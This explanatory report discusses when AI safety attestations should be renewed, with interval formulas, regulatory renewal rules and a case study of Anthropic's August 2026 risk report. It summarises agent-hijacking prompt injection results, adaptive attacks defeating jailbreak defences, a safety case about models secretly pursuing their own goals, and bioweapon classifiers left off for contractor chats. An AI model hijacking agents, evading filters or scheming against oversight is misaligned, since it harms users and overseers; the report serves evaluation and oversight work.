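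The retailer should give every emergency fix an owner and an end date, and treat its removal as another change. When Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround from Claude's software in August 2025, they exposed a second error that the workaround had been hiding.

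## How often should an attestation be renewed when no change has been detected?

Suppose the retailer makes no changes to its assistant after 1 March. A year later, every hash still matches and the detectors have raised no alarms. The evaluator's statement may still have become unreliable. The detectors may have missed a change, or the context may have changed because attackers have found better methods or people have started using the assistant in a new way.

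Missed changes matter most to a company that rents its model, because its tests can overlook small or rare changes. A retailer that runs its own model and hashes every file will miss far fewer, so its attestation goes out of date mainly through changes in context.

### Better attacks on the same system

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, showed how much a test result can depend on the attacks known at the time. It tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The strongest attack in the baseline test succeeded 11% of the time. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then wrote new attacks for the same unchanged model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not practised on.

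Defences added to a model can become outdated in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, using attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though the inventors of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Both results come from skilled teams that set out to break particular systems, so they show how wrong a safety claim can become but not how quickly this usually happens.

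An attack can also become more dangerous by becoming easier to repeat. The attestation of 1 March gives a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of getting at least one address in n attempts is 1 − 0.997ⁿ. That is 3% for ten attempts typed by hand, 26% for 100, and 95% for 1,000 attempts written and sent by a program. The statement that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed would still be true, but customers could no longer learn much from it about their safety.

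A claim that a model cannot do something can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because testers get better at elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do). In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers). The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but anyone who later applied those techniques to the same model could have measured a higher ability.

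New uses are harder to foresee than new attacks. Suppose the retailer's delivery drivers start using the assistant in September to look up addresses quickly. The evaluator tested the assistant with people posing as customers, but no one has tested it with a stranger posing as a driver.

An evaluator who repeats March's 2,000 attempts in September should expect about six leaks again, because the assistant is the same. A renewal needs current attacks, but if they raise the leak rate, the evaluator must determine whether the attacks improved or the assistant got worse. The retailer can find out by keeping a working copy of the March configuration and running both sets of attacks on both versions. The rates in this table are invented.

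| | March attacks | September attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March configuration | 0.3% | 2% |
| September configuration | 0.4% | 3% |

Most of the increase comes from better attacks, since even the March configuration leaks 2% of the time against them. The assistant has also changed, because the September configuration does worse against the same new attacks. Testing with the March attacks alone would barely have shown this change. A company that rents its model can't fill in the top right cell once the provider has replaced the March version.

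### A simple model of the interval

For missed changes there is at least a measured rate to start from. The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one within t years is

Pr(at least one change) = 1 − e^(−λt)

| Time since the attestation | Probability of at least one change, at λ = 0.86 |
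|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% |
| 90 days | 19% |
| 180 days | 35% |
| 1 year | 58% |

The right interval depends on costs as well as on how quickly doubt builds up. Let c be the cost of one attestation, h the cost of each day people rely on a stale one, and T the number of days between renewals. From here on, λ is the rate per day.

Renewals cost c/T per day. If λT is small, it is roughly the probability of a change during the interval. The change comes halfway through on average and leaves T/2 stale days, so stale reliance costs about hλT/2 per day. The total is

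cost per day = c/T + hλT/2

Renewing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (hλ))

Suppose an attestation costs $20,000 and each day of relying on a stale attestation costs $5,000 (both figures are invented). With λ = 0.86/365, the best interval is 58 days if we assume λT is small. Without that assumption it is 61 days, so the assumption makes little difference here.

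If the retailer adds a monitor that promptly catches 90% of changes, only 0.086 changes a year go unnoticed, and the best interval grows to 184 days. The yearly cost falls from about $250,000 to about $79,000, plus roughly $15,000 for evaluations after the changes the monitor catches. Since the cheapest monitors cost a few dollars a year, almost any company that rents a model should have one.

The next table shows how the interval depends on h.

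| Cost of a stale day | Best interval without a monitor | Best interval with a monitor that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 184 days | 583 days |
| $5,000 | 58 days | 184 days |
| $50,000 | 18 days | 58 days |

Renewing twice as often as is optimal, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. Misjudging h by a factor of four changes the calculated interval by a factor of two, so it also raises the total cost by only 25%.

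An estimate of h could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would change the renewal interval by a factor of ten. The value of h is an average over harmless changes, which cost nothing, and harmful ones. If one change in 20 makes the safety finding false, and a false finding costs $100,000 a day, h is $5,000 a day. Hardly anyone knows either of those numbers. If h is low enough, scheduled renewal costs more than it saves. With an attestation that costs $20,000 and 0.86 changes a year, no schedule pays for itself if h is below about $47 a day.

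The rate of changes is also uncertain, though it matters less. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 2.2 changes per endpoint-year at Fireworks, which would make the best renewal interval 36 days. At 0.4 changes per endpoint-year, about the highest rate consistent with OpenAI's record of no alarms, the best interval would be 85 days.

Changes may also come in clusters, for example when a provider replaces an old model and then adjusts the new one several times within a week. Five changes in one week count five times in λ but start only one stale period, so the formula makes renewals too frequent in quiet months. An average rate also doesn't predict when a cluster will occur. An announced retirement or a new model release is a better guide to when the next change will come.

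The most serious omission is context change, which no monitor of the model's outputs can detect. Let λ₁ be the rate of changes in the system, λ₂ the rate of context changes that undermine the claim, and m the share of system changes that the monitor catches. The rate to put into the formula is then

λ = (1 − m)λ₁ + λ₂

Suppose that one context change a year (another invented figure) undermines the claim. The best renewal interval is then 40 days without a monitor and only 52 days with one that catches 90% of system changes. A very good change detector can therefore justify a long interval only if attacks and uses are also stable.

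### Renewal terms in use

Existing rules differ widely in how long a statement may stand.

| Statement | Longest interval | What can bring renewal forward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Report on a provider's most capable models, under the EU Code of Practice | 6 months, with exemptions | Reasonable grounds to think that the safety argument no longer holds |
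| Provider's safety framework, under the EU Code of Practice | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate, or that the provider is not following it |
| EU AI Act certificate for high-risk uses outside regulated products | 4 years | A substantial modification, or withdrawal by the certifying body |
| EU AI Act certificate for regulated products | 5 years | The same |
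| Certificate for a website | 200 days, falling to 47 in March 2029 | Revocation, for example after someone steals a key |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Unchanged models are therefore reassessed along with new ones. If reports are six months apart, the information in one can be about seven months old by the time the next is published.

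Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic judged that the delay had improved the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The interval model treats every renewal as equally thorough, but a tight schedule can lower the quality of each one.

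Developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, such as a serious incident or a safeguard that has become less effective.

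The rules for reports on individual models are more relevant to an unchanged system. Under Measure 7.6, developers send the EU's AI Office updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They don't need to if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same since the last report. They are also exempt if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every risk.

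An unchanged model can thus go indefinitely without a scheduled update. The Code instead addresses changes in context by requiring the developer to update the report when new developments cast doubt on the old tests or "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". New uses and incidents with similar models also count. However, this duty begins only when the developer has grounds for doubt, and a developer that reads little outside research will find fewer grounds than one that follows it closely.

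OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also uses events as triggers. It covers a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Google DeepMind originally tied testing to technical progress. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

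An advantage of measuring the interval by progress instead of time is that the interval shortens when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. If the pace of progress doubles, compute grows 81-fold in a year, or ninefold in six months. The company would then have to report every three months instead of every six to keep the same amount of progress between reports. Faster progress probably also shortens the time that claims about old models remain valid, since attackers can use the newest models to write their attacks.

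Article 44 of the AI Act limits certificates to four or five years and allows an extension only after a new assessment. These limits seem long given the evidence on attacks. A company could hold a valid certificate in 2030 for a system that was tested before the attack methods of 2027 were known. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements, but someone has to discover the problem first.

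Websites have moved in the opposite direction, toward more frequent renewal. A web certificate shows that an encryption key belongs to a particular site, and browsers reject the certificate after it expires. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate issuers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. One reason is that browsers often fail to learn that an issuer has revoked a certificate, so the expiry date is the more dependable protection.

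Safety attestations have the same problem, because a customer who read the retailer's attestation in March may never check whether the evaluator has since suspended it. But they cost far more to renew than web certificates, which software renews automatically for almost nothing. If an attestation cost $10 instead of $20,000, the formula would give a renewal interval of about 31 hours. AI evaluators therefore have more to gain from automating as much of the renewal as they can than from copying the 47-day interval.

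### A safety case without an end date

Some developers state no renewal interval and rely on the safety argument to determine how long it applies. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacks either enough stealth or enough situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances).

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of this argument by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They recommend, among other things, that reviewers obtain a stated duration for any safety case and a justification for that duration.

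A model card is a developer's published description of a model's properties. The reviewers note that in this one, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, any model it develops before the next regular test will too. The company is therefore applying the test result to models that do not exist yet, and whether the result holds for them depends on how fast models improve.

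That assumption is particularly doubtful for this safety case. Situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to improve abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For example, a developer could state that the argument no longer holds once a model passes a given share of the stealth tests. Such a threshold is easier to justify than an expiry date, but it protects people only if the developer keeps running the tests.

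Anthropic has limited which models its safety arguments cover. Its pilot report of summer 2025 covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the report also covered future models within a stated scope. The claims about automated research in Anthropic's report of February 2026 were narrower, applying only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that they did not extend to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A narrow scope makes an old argument harder to misuse, but it leaves a stronger model uncovered if the developer starts using that model before writing the next report.

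### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second regular risk report, which described the situation as of 15 July. By November, outside reviewers had challenged one of its main claims. The case helps distinguish sound statements that later events make outdated from statements that were faulty from the start.

The disputed claim was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up in the public version of the report, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic also said it was less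 confident in this assessment than before.

METR's staff had access to a private version of the report and much other internal data. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold by that date. In an estimate METR published the same day, most of its team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

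Research may have sped up after July, so the October estimate cannot show that the August report was wrong. What Anthropic knew in August is better evidence. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

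An estimate this uncertain and this close to the threshold does not support a plain "not yet". Even in METR's later analysis, which had more data, the main measure gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95%-style range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Under Reynolds's proposed three-verdict standard, the claim was unresolved in August. The public wording was therefore too confident when Anthropic published it, although nobody has shown that the claim was false.

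In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, less than three months after a statement that it had not. It based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A shorter interval would have made the report less likely to be overtaken, but it would not have fixed the overconfidence. Outsiders found that because they could compare the public wording with the private evidence. Their review appeared 83 days after the report and 113 days after its coverage date, when the next report could have been due within days. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative.

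Other parts of the August report held up differently over time. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. New evidence of this kind can weaken an old claim even if the model it describes has not changed.

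The report also disclosed a fault that no change detector would have found. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the safeguard, until April 2026. A detector compares the present with a baseline, and any baseline from those 11 months would have contained the same gap. Anthropic published its February report during this period. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the result as a retroactive downgrade of the earlier rating.

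The retailer could have a similar fault. If the evaluator's 2,000 attempts all went through the website, nobody would know that the safety classifier had never been connected to the assistant in the retailer's phone app. Later comparisons wouldn't reveal the fault, because the app would not have changed. A renewal should therefore check some of the original assumptions from scratch, including which routes to the assistant the safeguards cover, as well as look for differences since the last test.

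### A date or an event?

Renewing an attestation after events focuses testing where the risk is. A published attack that works on the assistant is a good reason to test it the next day, even if the attestation has five months left, but six months without such an event is not. Renewal after events also suits capability claims, which can become false within a week if a developer finds a better way to prompt its model.

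But somebody has to notice the event, decide that it matters and pay for a test whose result may be unwelcome. A retailer has no staff who follow research on jailbreaks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that progress in estimating AI risks depends partly on institutions that can keep risk models up to date. Such an institution could also tell attestation holders when a new attack affects systems like theirs, much as existing services warn companies about flaws in ordinary software.

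A fixed renewal date works even if nobody is monitoring the model. It covers changes that detectors missed, attacks that the retailer never heard of and faults in the original test. Customers can also check it easily because it is printed on the attestation. However, people may take an unexpired date as proof that all is well, even though an attestation with a year to run can fail in its first week.

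It is sensible to renew on a fixed date or when a change is detected, whichever comes first, as the EU Code does for frameworks. The retailer runs its own model and hashes its files, so the date mostly has to cover changes in context. If one context change a year undermines the claim and each day of relying on the stale attestation costs $500, the formula gives 171 days. At $5,000 a day, it gives 54. Six months would then be a reasonable upper limit for a shop that could leak an occasional address, but far too long for a company that holds medical records.

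Between renewals, the retailer could spend a few hours each month trying newly published attacks on the assistant, making about 300 attempts. This should reveal an attack that works one time in 20, though it will not measure the leak rate precisely. The attestation should be suspended at once if an attack succeeds that often, if there is a leak to a real customer, or if people such as the delivery drivers are found to be using the assistant in a way that nobody tested.

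The expiry date should be firm, and the evaluator should start several weeks before it. If the work still runs three days late, as Anthropic's did in 2024, the retailer should let the attestation lapse for those days rather than rush the evaluation, because customers can see that an attestation has expired but can't see that an evaluation was rushed.
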